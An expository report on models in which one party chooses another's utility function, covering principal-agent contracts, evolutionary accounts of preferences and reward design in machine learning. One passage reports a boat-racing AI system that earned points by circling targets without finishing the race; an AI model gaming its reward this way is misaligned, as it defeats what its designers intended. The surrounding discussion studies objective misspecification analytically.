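# Complete information when one party chooses another's utility function

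## What the selector and the actor are assumed to know

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes its holder prefers. Economists ordinarily take a person's utility function as given and work out what the person will do. In a smaller literature, spread over economics, evolutionary theory and computer science, researchers suppose that one party can choose the utility function that another will then maximise, and ask which function the first party should choose. This report calls the party that chooses the function the selector and the party that acts on it the actor. Most authors call them principal and agent, or designer and agent.

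Four settings recur in this work. Natural selection shapes what an animal wants, and the payoff that matters is the number of offspring. A firm's owner picks a manager, who may have aims besides profit. A government appoints a central banker, who may care more about inflation than the public does. A machine's designer writes the reward function (a score to raise) or loss function (a penalty to lower) used to train it.

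Many of these models assume, often in a single line, that the selector and the actor have the same information and that both can foresee the exact outcome of each action. Some well-known results require both assumptions, some require only one, and some hold without either.

### The model and its timing

Let V be the selector's own utility function. V(a, s) is what the selector gets when the actor takes action a and the state of the world is s. The state covers everything that matters and that the actor cannot control: whether it rains, where the prey is, how many customers turn up. Events run in this order:

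1. The selector chooses a utility function U for the actor.
2. The actor receives U, looks at its own information I, and takes the action with the highest expected U given I.
3. The consequences arrive, and the selector receives V(a, s).

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely that outcome is if the actor takes the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker values being dry but encumbered at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

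The actor chooses the available action that maximizes E[U(a, s) | I], and the selector chooses the U whose resulting action maximizes its own expected V. The selector cares only about the actor's choice, not how much U the actor gets, so any two functions that produce the same choices are equally good to it. Doubling every number in U, or adding ten to each, changes no choices, so "U equals V" means equal up to such a rescaling. A utility function is aligned if it leads the actor to do what the selector would do with the actor's information. The first best is a stricter standard, the payoff the selector would get if it knew everything that either party knows and could take the action itself.

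Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, use nearly this model. Their selector is nature, and V is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality. Nature "observes" the features of the environment that hold steady over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food, while the individual observes local conditions, such as the position and strength of its prey. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that nature's choice is a metaphor for trial and error over many generations, through which individuals whose wants best promoted their own fitness came to dominate the population. The model omits this process and has nature pick the winning function at once.

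### Choosing wants and paying for behaviour

Ordinary principal-agent theory assumes that the agent already has preferences. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973), principal and agent each have a fixed utility function. The agent picks an act, the act and chance together produce a payoff w, and the principal can influence the act only through a fee f(w) that depends on that payoff. The agent maximises its expected utility from the fee. The principal knows how the agent will respond to each fee schedule and picks the one that maximises its own expected utility from the remainder, w − f(w). *Contract Theory* (Carroll, 2021) adds a cost to the agent for each action and the option to refuse the contract. The principal proposes a contract, and if the agent accepts, it acts unobserved and the principal pays it according to the output.

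In a principal-agent model, the principal must pay for all of the agent's motivation, and must pay enough to keep the agent from leaving. A selector who can install U faces neither constraint, because a U that makes the actor enjoy hard work is no harder to install than one that makes the actor loathe it. In slides from May 2012, Rayo and Robson listed three differences: utility can attach to any action directly, the actor has no prior preferences such as a dislike of effort, and the principal holds information that it cannot communicate. The last difference reverses the usual assumption, found in Carroll's account, that the agent has superior information.

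The two models overlap in places. Carroll shows that if the agent is indifferent to risk and can afford to lose money, the principal does best by "selling the firm", which means the agent keeps all the output and pays the principal a fixed sum. Each extra dollar of output then goes to the agent, who picks the action that maximizes output minus cost. This has roughly the same effect as a selector setting U equal to V. The arrangement fails when the agent is averse to risk or has no money to lose, but neither problem arises when the selector writes the preferences from scratch.

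Both models also become trivial if reward can depend directly on the act. Ross observes that the principal could then use the fee to force any act they wanted, and that the theory would lose much of its interest. In Rayo and Robson, the equivalent is a U that equals 1 for the ideal action in the exact circumstances and 0 for anything else. This makes the actor an automaton, and they set it aside as unrealistic for humans, who draw inferences and change their choices accordingly.

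Some problems fit either model. In Rogoff (1985), *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, society chooses a central banker based on the banker's preferences. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* compares this approach with a contract tied to inflation and with an assigned inflation target. It finds that the right target does as well as the best contract and better than Rogoff's banker when output and unemployment do not persist from one period to the next.

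Which model suits artificial intelligence is less settled. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI systems differ less from human agents than they seem to. It notes that human agents come with their own utility functions, whereas an AI system's goal comes from its designer, so the system seems to need no incentive to behave. But it argues that the reward function the designer wrote may differ from what the designer wanted, and that once training has begun there are two parties with different aims. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and treats a badly defined objective function as a principal-agent problem in the economists' sense, which conflates two kinds of failure. Economists mostly study an agent with separate interests who knows or does something the principal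 cannot see, whereas a selector who writes down the wrong U can fail even when nobody hides anything.

### Four assumptions that authors often make together

Papers in which one party chooses U for another tend to rely on some or all of the following:

1. Shared information: selector and actor have the same evidence and the same beliefs about the state of the world when the actor chooses.
2. Perfect information about outcomes: before the choice, the parties know for certain what each available action leads to.
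3. Control: the selector can install exactly the U it chooses, and can predict what the actor will do with it.
4. Observability: other players know U before they make their own moves.

The first two assumptions together are "complete information" in the broad sense that gives the subject its name. The third and fourth are usually left unstated, although much depends on them.

Ross explicitly assumes that principal and agent hold the same subjective beliefs about the state. He worries that this is "throwing out the baby with the bath water", because the principal may be hiring the agent for what the agent knows. The same worry applies to machines. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that people and AI agents are likely to have different information and that the differences are likely to persist, since monitoring is costly and even seeing an agent's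 internal states would not reliably reveal its intent.

Two parties with the same evidence can still hold different beliefs. Game theorists usually rule this out with a convention named after John Harsanyi, under which all players start with the same probabilities and differ only because of what they observe. Rasmusen (2009) gives the example of two countries on the brink of war. Under the convention, a modeler can't just assume that Germany puts its chance of victory at 0.8 and France puts it at 0.4. Both must start at 0.4 and agree that the chance would be 0.8 if a certain German general were a genius, and then Germany alone learns that he is one. The convention is convenient but can be false for real actors. In the model in *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), the actor has to interpret every kind of signal by one fixed rule, however reliable the signal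 is, so it could see all the evidence and still misjudge it.

Ross also makes half of the third assumption explicit by giving the principal complete knowledge of how fees translate into acts. Examples from machine learning show how strong this assumption is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored well by circling the targets without ever finishing the race, which its designers had not anticipated.

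The three-step model also treats the actor's information I as independent of U, which is not true of a machine in training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One version used a loss function that gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of other classes, to reflect the greater harm of a missed case. The other was trained without weights, and its predictions were adjusted afterwards. The second version did better in every run, even by the weighted measure. They argue that a loss function governs what a machine learns as well as how it chooses, and that the weights were right for choosing but weakened the incentive to learn.

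The fourth assumption matters only when there are other players, but it can then determine the result. Vickers (1989), *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, opens with a remark by the strategist Thomas Schelling about handing authority to "a military commander of known motivation", then considers a monopolist facing a possible entrant. Once the entrant has entered the market, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting. Hiring a manager who likes to fight could therefore keep the entrant out, but only if the entrant knows what the manager likes.

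### Complete, perfect and symmetric information

Game theorists use these words more narrowly. Rasmusen defines four terms, and variants of poker supply an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | A poker rule that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Chance makes no opening move, or every player sees it | Dealer deals all cards face up; each player then secretly discards one |
| Symmetric | No player has information that the others lack | Dealer deals all cards face down, and nobody may look |
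| Perfect | Every player who moves knows exactly what has happened so far | Dealer deals all cards face up, and players bet in turn |
| Certain | Chance makes no move after the players start to move | Each player looks only at their own hand, and no more cards follow |

Shared information is close to symmetric information, plus Harsanyi's convention that players with the same evidence hold the same beliefs. Perfect information about outcomes requires more than perfect information in the game theorist's sense. If the dealer turns all the cards up, takes bets and then deals one more card to each player, information is perfect throughout, yet nobody can know in advance who will win. To know the outcome in advance, a player needs both perfect information and certainty, and must also know what the other players will do.

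Economists also use "complete information" loosely, to mean that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. If "everyone" includes rivals, this usage implies the fourth assumption, observability, but leaves open whether the actor knows the weather. Under Rasmusen's stricter definitions, a rival who doesn't see the selector's choice of U lacks perfect information, because a player, not chance, made that move.

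A coin toss shows how the first two assumptions differ. Suppose the actor can either secure a payoff worth 5 to the selector or take a bet on a fair coin that yields 12 on heads and nothing on tails. If neither party has seen the coin, they share the same information but don't know how the bet will turn out. Its expected value is 6, so both judge it the better option, and a loss on tails reflects bad luck rather than a conflict of aims. Now suppose the actor alone looks at the coin before choosing. The actor then knows every outcome for certain, and the selector does not. An actor who wants what the selector wants will bet if the coin shows heads and take the 5 if it shows tails, which raises the selector's expected payoff to 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5. If only the selector has looked, that knowledge can still affect the actor's choice, provided the selector can build it into U.

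The umbrella example shows how the second assumption makes the selector's task easier. If the walker's utilities are changed to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with free hands, the ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 from taking it. A selector who held the first set of values but installed the second would therefore get the wrong choice from an actor unsure of the weather. An actor who knew the weather would still choose correctly every time, taking the umbrella in rain and leaving it in sunshine. A selector need only get the ranking right when outcomes are certain, but under uncertainty the distances between the utilities matter too, so a U that looks like a harmless approximation to V can make the actor choose wrongly.

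### Whether U should equal V

Rayo and Robson show that a utility function that counts only offspring is optimal for an individual who knows everything nature knows. Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar result for an actor who fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world. Both results depend on what the actor knows and can work out, and both assume it has control. Neither requires perfect information about outcomes, which can depend on luck to any degree as long as the actor weighs the odds correctly.

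In two groups of papers, the selector can do better by giving the actor a utility function U that differs from the selector's own, V, but the reasons are unrelated. The first group assumes that the actor lacks some of the selector's information. If nature has "learned" that fatty food is valuable and the individual has no way of knowing it, a taste for fat can do better than a desire for offspring alone. The second group can still assume that the selector and the actor share information and that outcomes are known, but it requires other people to know U. Rogoff's central banker and the monopolist's combative manager serve their selectors well because other people behave differently when they know what the banker or the manager wants. Telling the actor what the selector knows therefore gives the selector less reason to depart from V, while telling a rival what U is can give the selector more.

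## The case for giving the actor the selector's own utility function

A short proof shows that when the actor knows everything the selector knows, and nobody else responds to the actor's utility function U, no choice of U serves the selector better than the selector's own utility function, V.

Let a*(I) be the action with the highest expected V given the information I. An actor whose utility function is V takes a*(I), because that is what maximising V means. An actor with some other function U takes an action a_U(I), which may or may not be the same one. Since no available action has a higher expected V than a*(I),

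E[V(a_U(I), s) | I] ≤ E[V(a*(I), s) | I].

This holds for every possible value of I, so it also holds on average over everything the actor might learn. Rayo and Robson's version of this solution is a utility function that counts only offspring, which they call "trivially optimal".

The argument can hold even if outcomes depend on luck or the actor knows more than the selector. The ally principle, the claim that a selector does best by delegating to the actor whose preferences are closest to its own, is meant to cover the second case. But both parties must assign the same probabilities to the states, given I. V must also depend only on the action and the state, which fails if a rival changes its plans on learning U. Finally, the actor must be able to find the best action and take it.

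Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the result with a simulated bird that searched a small grid for worms. Its designer cared only about how many it ate. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, and at each depth they looked for the reward function that led it to eat the most. The bird had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal from some squares. Once it could, no other reward function did better than the designer's own.

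### One choice under three states of knowledge

Suppose the actor chooses between a safe option, worth 4 to the selector, and a risky one, worth 10 in a good state and 0 in a bad state. The two states are equally likely. The selector is considering giving the actor either its own utility function, V, or the square root of V. The square root turns payoffs of 0, 4 and 10 into utilities of 0, 2 and about 3.16, so a large payoff counts for less than it would under V and the actor becomes cautious.

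If both parties know the state, an actor with either utility function takes the risky option in the good state and the safe one in the bad state, so the selector earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average.

If neither knows the state, the functions lead to different choices. An actor with V compares an expected 5 with a certain 4 and takes the risk, which earns the selector 5 on average. An actor with the square root of V compares an expected 0.5 × 3.16 = 1.58 with a certain 2 and takes the certain option, which earns the selector 4.

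If only the actor knows the state, it again picks the better option each time, and the selector earns 7 with either function. A selector who gave a direct order instead would have to choose without knowing the state. The best order would be to take the risk, which earns the selector 5.

| Who knows the state | Delegate with U = V | Delegate with U = √V | Give a direct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 7 | 7 |
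| Neither | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Only the actor | 7 | 7 | 5 |

V and its square root lead to different earnings only when the actor doesn't know the state, because the curvature of U (whether each extra unit of payoff adds more or less utility than the last) makes no difference when the actor knows every outcome. Delegating with V beats a direct order only when the actor knows something the selector doesn't, so it has no advantage when they have the same information, whether or not they know the state.

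Differing beliefs can also lower the selector's expected utility. An actor who has V but puts the chance of the good state at 0.3 values the risky option at 3, so it chooses the safe one. Under the selector's beliefs, that choice lowers expected utility by 1, even though the actor and the selector want the same thing.

### Other functions that do as well

V is never the only function that works, because rescaling it to kV + c, where k is positive and c is any constant (a positive affine transformation), changes no choices.

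The converse comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates for machine learning. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles as that person does, and it is unique up to positive affine transformations. An actor that has to agree with the selector about every possible gamble therefore needs U = kV + c, with k > 0.

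When the actor faces only a few gambles, more utility functions lead it to choose as the selector would, but a function that works for those gambles can fail for others. In the example with the state unknown, raising V to any power above about 0.76 still makes the actor take the risky option, as V does. If V is squared, for instance, the actor compares an expected 50 with 16. But if the safe option were worth 6 instead of 4, the same actor would compare 50 with 36 and take a gamble worth an expected 5 to the selector over a certain 6.

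When the actor knows every outcome, any strictly increasing transformation of V works as well as V, and the selector could even use a different transformation in each state. Ross observes that curvature can also be harmless under uncertainty if one act yields at least as much as every other in every state. If the risky option yielded 10 or 5 instead of 10 or 0, both cautious and reckless actors would choose it over a certain 4 without knowing the state.

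The selector could also give the actor the automaton's U, which assigns 1 to the best action and 0 to any other. If the actor didn't know the state, U would assign 1 to taking the risk. If the actor knew the state, U would assign 1 to the risky option in the good state and to the safe option in the bad one. This always works, but the selector must first work out the best action for every piece of information the actor might have. It doesn't have to do this if it gives the actor V. In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the designer's reward function scores outcomes and the agent has to learn which policies lead to them, so a designer can reward a result without knowing how to bring it about.

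When the actor makes a series of choices, still more utility functions lead to the same best choices. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a method called potential shaping never changes which policies are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues build on that result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). In potential shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), with zero for states that end the task. A move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When these extras are discounted and added up over a whole path, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. The actor can't change where it started, so every path gains or loses the same amount.

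For example, a plain bonus for capturing the opponent's queen might lead a chess program to chase the queen and lose the game. With a shaped bonus, the program gains reward when it captures the queen and loses the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when the game ends, so it still does best by winning.

### Actors that do not simply maximise

All these equivalences assume an actor that reliably takes the action with the highest expected U. Researchers often model people and machines as "Boltzmann-rational" instead, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions make such an actor behave identically only if they differ by potential shaping and by changes that preserve the expected reward of each action in each state, so doubling the reward can change the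 actor's behavior.

In the example with the state unknown, under one standard setting of the model, an actor with V takes the risky option about 73 per cent of the time, which earns the selector 4.73. If the selector gives the actor 2V instead, the actor takes the risky option 88 per cent of the time and the selector earns 4.88. So a selector with an error-prone actor does better by giving it an exaggerated version of V.

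Developers commonly train a language model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty keeps the model's output fluent, but it also means that the proof that U should equal V no longer applies. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers to a political question. The original model gives a left-leaning answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With those values as the rewards, the adjusted model is neutral only 23 per cent of the time, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, it is neutral 69 per cent of the time, and the user's expected utility is 1.69.

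The second pair of rewards is the first with 1 subtracted and the result tripled. This is a positive affine transformation, which would not change what a pure maximiser does. Very large rewards can push the model into incoherent text that scores well, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward at a limit B. They prove that the best capped reward gives B to every answer the user values above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average utility the user ends up getting. This reward resembles the U that assigns 1 or 0, except that it separates good answers from bad ones instead of singling out the best.

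### Writing the selector's goals as rewards

So far we have assumed that the selector has a utility function, V, that it can give to the actor. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, a designer has to express V as a stream of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that any goal can be expressed this way, which is known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, including when a designer has the goal and a separate agent pursues it.

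In that case, the designer must have preferences over gambles whose outcomes are sequences of the designer's own observations. Those preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions:

- The designer can compare any two gambles.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of the two the designer prefers.
- Given a best, a middle and a worst gamble, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

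Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Adding the same event to the start of two sequences may weaken the designer's preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that event, but may not reverse it. A reward that depends only on the latest observation can express the designer's goal if and only if all five conditions hold.

Some reasonable goals fail the test, such as getting as much of one thing as possible while keeping the average of another at or above a limit. A plan that breaks the limit by itself can meet it when mixed with a safer plan, so mixing two plans with the same third one can reverse their ranking. In the designer-and-agent case, the theorem guarantees a reward that ranks policies as the designer does, but not that the agent will find the best policy. The designer may also observe things that the agent can't, and the reward may depend on them.

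### Paid agents and forcing contracts

Economists have a matching result for agents who work for pay. A principal cannot give an employee the utility function V, but if it can see everything the employee does, it can make the wage depend on those actions. *Moral Hazard* (1999), a set of lecture notes, describes three contracts that work equally well under full information. Let e* be the effort the principal wants and w* the lowest wage at which the agent will supply it. A forcing contract pays w* for exactly e* and nothing for any other effort. A threshold contract pays w* for e* or more, and the agent supplies exactly e* because it dislikes effort. Under a linear contract, pay rises with effort at a constant rate, set so that e* is the agent's best choice.

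Ross had the forcing contract in mind when he set aside fees that depend directly on the act. He also describes a version of U = kV + c for an agent who is paid a fee. Suppose the fee schedule divides the proceeds so that the principal's utility from its share always equals a positive multiple of the agent's utility from the fee, plus a constant. The two then rank all risky prospects alike, and the agent always picks the act that the principal most wants. Only some pairs of utility functions allow such a division without waste, and for those pairs the fee is a linear function of the payoff.

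If each level of effort always produces its own distinct output, the principal can infer the effort from the output and pay accordingly, without watching the agent. When luck also affects output, the principal can't tell whether a poor result came from idleness or misfortune.

Sharing information about the state does not solve this problem, and an example in *Moral Hazard* shows that it can make things worse. In the example, investors hire a Broadway producer who could embezzle from the show.

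| How the show does | Probability | Revenue if the producer is honest | Revenue if the producer embezzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.5 | −100 | −100 |
| Minor success | 0.3 | 450 | −100 |
| Major success | 0.2 | 575 | 400 |

Revenue of 400 proves theft, so a contract that punishes the producer severely for that result and pays 100 otherwise keeps the producer honest. The investors then expect a profit of 100. Now suppose that the investors and the producer both learn in advance whether the show will be a major success. If it won't be, the producer can steal without any risk that revenue will be 400. The investors would expect a profit of only 6.25 from such a show even if the producer were honest and earned a wage of 100. To deter theft, they must now make the wage vary with revenue, and a producer who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept that. If the extra pay is more than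 6.25, the investors give up on these shows. A selector who can install V never has this problem, because an actor who wants what the selector wants has no reason to steal.

The example also qualifies a claim in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, by the philosopher Travis LaCroix, that in economics conflicting aims are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. They are not necessary because an agent with the principal's aims can still act wrongly if it lacks the principal's information. In the example of the safe and risky options, an actor with V who doesn't know that the state is bad takes the risk and earns nothing, while a selector who knew would have chosen the safe option and earned 4. Conflicting aims are not sufficient because, with symmetric information, the principal can write a contract that brings about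 the act it wants. But information is symmetric in this sense only if the principal can also see the act. The investors know as much about the show's prospects as the producer does, but they still have a principal-agent problem because they can't see what he does.

LaCroix makes an exception for artificial intelligence, where a badly specified objective can cause trouble by itself. The actor whose utility function is the square root of V is an example. When neither party knows the state, they have the same information, yet this actor leaves the selector 1 worse off, and there is no contract to correct the mistake.

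### What the assumption buys, and what it leaves unexplained

Economists use the best outcome the parties could achieve with shared information as a benchmark, called the first best. *Moral Hazard* contrasts it with the second best, the most the parties can achieve given what they don't know and can't write into a contract. The difference between the two is the welfare lost to the agency problem.

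The benchmark also lets an analyst separate conflicts of aim from gaps in knowledge. When neither party knows the state, the most the selector can earn is 5. An actor with the square root of V earns it 4, and since both parties know the same things, the loss of 1 must come from the difference in aims. When only the actor knows the state, the most the selector can earn is 7. A direct order earns it 5, and since the selector is following its own aims, the loss of 2 must come from the selector's ignorance. In a model where both aims and information differ, a loss can have both causes, and they can be hard to tell apart.

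The assumption also saves a great deal of work. In general, the selector must predict what the actor would do with each possible U, then choose the U with the best result. When U = V is optimal, the selector can skip this search. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral dissertation in computer science, describes an experiment that shows how large the search can be. A simulated animal could be in any of three states of hunger, and Sorg tried 39 possible rewards for each state. This gave nearly 60,000 reward functions, and testing each one required repeated simulations. Sorg and colleagues call the usual practice of giving the agent the designer's own goals a "powerful and simple constraint", and they accept that abandoning it makes design more complex.

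The principal has more work to do when the agent's beliefs differ from its own. Earlier models of contracts for a series of decisions assumed that the principal and agent agree on how actions lead to results. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) drops that assumption, so its principal must use some contracts to learn what the agent believes before it can write a nearly optimal one.

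When the parties share their information, the selector has no reason to delegate, because a direct order earns exactly as much as an actor with V. If giving orders didn't reduce the selector's payoff, the selector would be indifferent between the two, so the model can't explain why owners hire managers or why animals have wants instead of fixed routines. This is a sound objection to using the model to explain delegation, though not to using it as a benchmark, and it applies only when information is shared. Making outcomes uncertain doesn't restore a reason to delegate, because a selector and an actor who are equally ignorant both earn 5.

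Some reasons to delegate remain even when the actor knows no more than the selector. Ross mentions comparative advantage, since the agent's time may be cheaper or it may be better placed to do the job. He also considers why a principal who knows exactly how the agent will respond doesn't just tell it what to do, and answers that checking whether the agent obeyed may cost too much. A selector may also want rivals to know that somebody with different aims is in charge.

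Two parties can also have the same evidence without having drawn the same conclusions from it. The designer of a chess program has the same information as the program, namely the rules and the position on the board, but can't work out the best move. Sorg gives this as a general reason for building goals into a machine instead of behaviour, since the best behaviour may be too complicated to compute in advance, even for a designer who knows exactly what they want. Nature is in a similar position because it would have to fix an animal's instructions before the animal is born. Rayo and Robson speculate that an intelligent animal able to work out what its surroundings call for is probably more efficient than one hard-wired with an immense list of instructions.

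## The case that utility functions exist to carry knowledge the actor lacks

People want food, sex, warmth, prestige and a pleasant view for their own sake. Jeremy Bentham listed 26 kinds of simple pleasure and pain. But if nature does best by giving an animal a goal instead of a list of instructions, the obvious goal is offspring, because selection depends only on them. A rational creature with only that goal would treat food as most people treat money, purely as a means. People will also have fewer children in order to have more of other things. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell.

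Robson, Samuelson and Swinkels, and Rayo and Robson explain this by distinguishing the lasting facts that selection has responded to from the passing facts that only the individual can see. Nature can't communicate the lasting facts to the individual, so a taste for fat takes the place of a belief about fat that the animal doesn't have.

### Why not just count offspring?

Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an animal has far too few offspring to learn by trial which way of living produces the most young. In a stable population a couple leaves about two surviving children, so the animal's life would be over by the time it had useful data.

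Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual with no prior preference tries each option once, commits to whichever yielded more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to A only two-thirds of the time. The option it commits to yields about 1.56 offspring on average, against 1.67 for an individual born preferring A. At those rates, the type born preferring A would double in number relative to the other roughly every ten generations.

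An animal finds food much more often than it has offspring, so it can learn quickly which behaviour brings food. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, models this with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull yields some consumption, and each level of consumption leads to an expected rate of offspring. An individual whose utility function is that rate can do as well as evolution allows by following a simple rule that requires no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves that any rule that does this well for every possible pair of machines must behave as if it had this utility function.

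So nature supplies the value of each outcome, and the individual works out how to get the good ones. Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue, which could look only a few moves ahead and then had to score the resulting position. If the scores come from a statistical analysis of many finished games, the program can use information from those games even though it can't search its own game to the end.

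Robson also argues that utility functions are economical. Suppose an animal may face any two of 100 possible meals. Nature could fix the better choice for every pair, which takes 4,950 settings, or it could give each meal a utility, which takes 100.

### Four cases

In Rayo and Robson's model, an individual chooses an action x, and its fitness y depends on x and on the state of the world, σ. Nature observes an imperfect signal s about the state, and the individual observes another imperfect signal, t. (Earlier, s stood for the state itself.) Which utility functions will work depends on whether the individual knows s and whether U can depend on t.

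| | U can depend on t | U cannot depend on t |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knows s | I. Fitness alone works, and so does an automaton's U | II. Fitness alone works |
| Individual does not know s | III. An automaton's U works | IV. Fitness plus a term in x and s works, under certain conditions |

In cases I and II the individual knows everything nature knows, and the proof that U should equal V applies. Rayo and Robson reject both cases as descriptions of people. People aren't born knowing that a healthy child depends partly on whether the parents' immune systems are compatible, and they can't see whether a mate's immune system is compatible with theirs. Instead, mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good.

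Case III needs the automaton's U, which Rayo and Robson set aside as unrealistic, although human wants do respond somewhat to local conditions. For example, a cold drink is pleasant to someone who is too hot. The remaining case is IV, where the individual doesn't know s and U doesn't depend on what the individual sees.

### The term that nature adds

In case IV, using fitness alone as the utility function almost never leads to the right action. The right action changes as s rises, but an individual who maximises expected fitness given t ignores s, so it can choose correctly for at most one value of s.

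Rayo and Robson's theorem says that nature can correct this by adding one term to fitness:

U = y + α(x, s).

With the right α, the individual takes the action that someone who saw both signals would take, for every s and every t. The selector gets its first best even though neither party ever learns what the other knows. The theorem assumes that each pair of signals has a single best action, and it also needs the following:

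- A higher s or a higher t makes high values of the state more likely, and a higher t does so even for someone who doesn't know s.
- Fitness is a smooth function of the action, and each further step in one direction helps less than the one before.
- A higher state increases the benefit of doing more of each action.
- If the action has several parts, doing more of one never reduces the benefit of doing more of another.

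An example with one action shows how the term works. Fitness is −(x − σ)², where x is the action and σ is the state, so the individual does best by matching its action to the state. The prior is flat, meaning that no state is likelier than any other before the signals arrive. Each signal equals the state plus a normally distributed error, and its precision is 1 divided by the variance of that error. Nature has received the signal s = 10, with precision p_s = 3, and the individual receives t = 14, with precision p_t = 1.

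Someone with both signals would average them, weighting each by its precision, and choose (3 × 10 + 1 × 14)/4 = 11. An individual who maximises fitness knowing only t chooses 14. The corrected utility function is

U = −(x − σ)² − (p_s/p_t)(x − s)² = −(x − σ)² − 3(x − 10)².

The individual still believes the state is around 14. Apart from a constant, its expected utility is −(x − 14)² − 3(x − 10)², which is −12 at x = 11 and −16 at 10 and 12. It therefore chooses 11, although it knows nothing about s and would predict more offspring from choosing 14.

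Nature finds this term by working backwards from each action x to the t that would have made x the right choice. With s = 10, that is t = 4x − 30. An individual who had seen that t and was considering x would believe that a little more x raises fitness at the rate 2(t − x), which is 6(x − 10). Nature gives α the opposite slope, −6(x − 10), so the two slopes cancel exactly when x is the right action. Integrating α's slope gives −3(x − 10)². With this term, the individual wants more x when x is below the right action and less when it is above.

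The formula agrees with Rayo and Robson's, which gives the term a weight of λ/(1 − λ), where λ is nature's share of the total precision. Here λ is 0.75, so the weight is 3. If nature's signal is worthless, the weight falls to zero and the individual pursues fitness alone. If the signal is perfect, the weight grows without limit and the individual does s. Rayo and Robson also measure how far nature has shifted the individual's choice, using the slope, at the chosen action, of expected fitness as the individual sees it. In the example, the slope is 6. Their 2012 draft omits a factor of 2 that comes from the square and gives the measure as λ(t − s), which would be 3, but this error doesn't affect the utility function.

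Signals that differ by 4 would be rare at these precisions, so the example exaggerates the stakes of a typical choice. Averaged over all possible signals, expected fitness is −0.25 with the corrected U, −1 with fitness alone, and −0.33 for an animal that ignores its own signal and does s. Most of the benefit comes from nature's knowledge, and the animal's own signal adds only a little. If the precisions were swapped, the animal's signal would provide most of the benefit.

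### Work, bears and imitation

Rayo and Robson apply the same idea to effort. Suppose fitness is σx − c(x), where x is effort, σ is what each unit of effort earns and c(x) is its cost. The best U then multiplies the felt cost of effort by 1/(1 − λ) and adds a direct reward for working, in proportion to s. With λ = 0.75, work feels four times as costly as it is, but it is also enjoyable in itself. If c(x) is x²/2 and the signals are again 10 and 14, an individual who cares only for fitness puts in 14 units of effort, and the corrected U reduces this to the right level, 11. Because λ varies from task to task, the same effort can feel harder in one task than in another. Rayo and Robson suggest that walking ten kilometres seems less tiring with a magnificent view than on the way to work.

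They also describe a hiker crossing Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall, because the hiker meets so many of them, but polar bears are more frightening. Nature's information about large animals with fangs is precise, and a hiker seldom has a good reason to approach one. People often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave that decision to the hiker.

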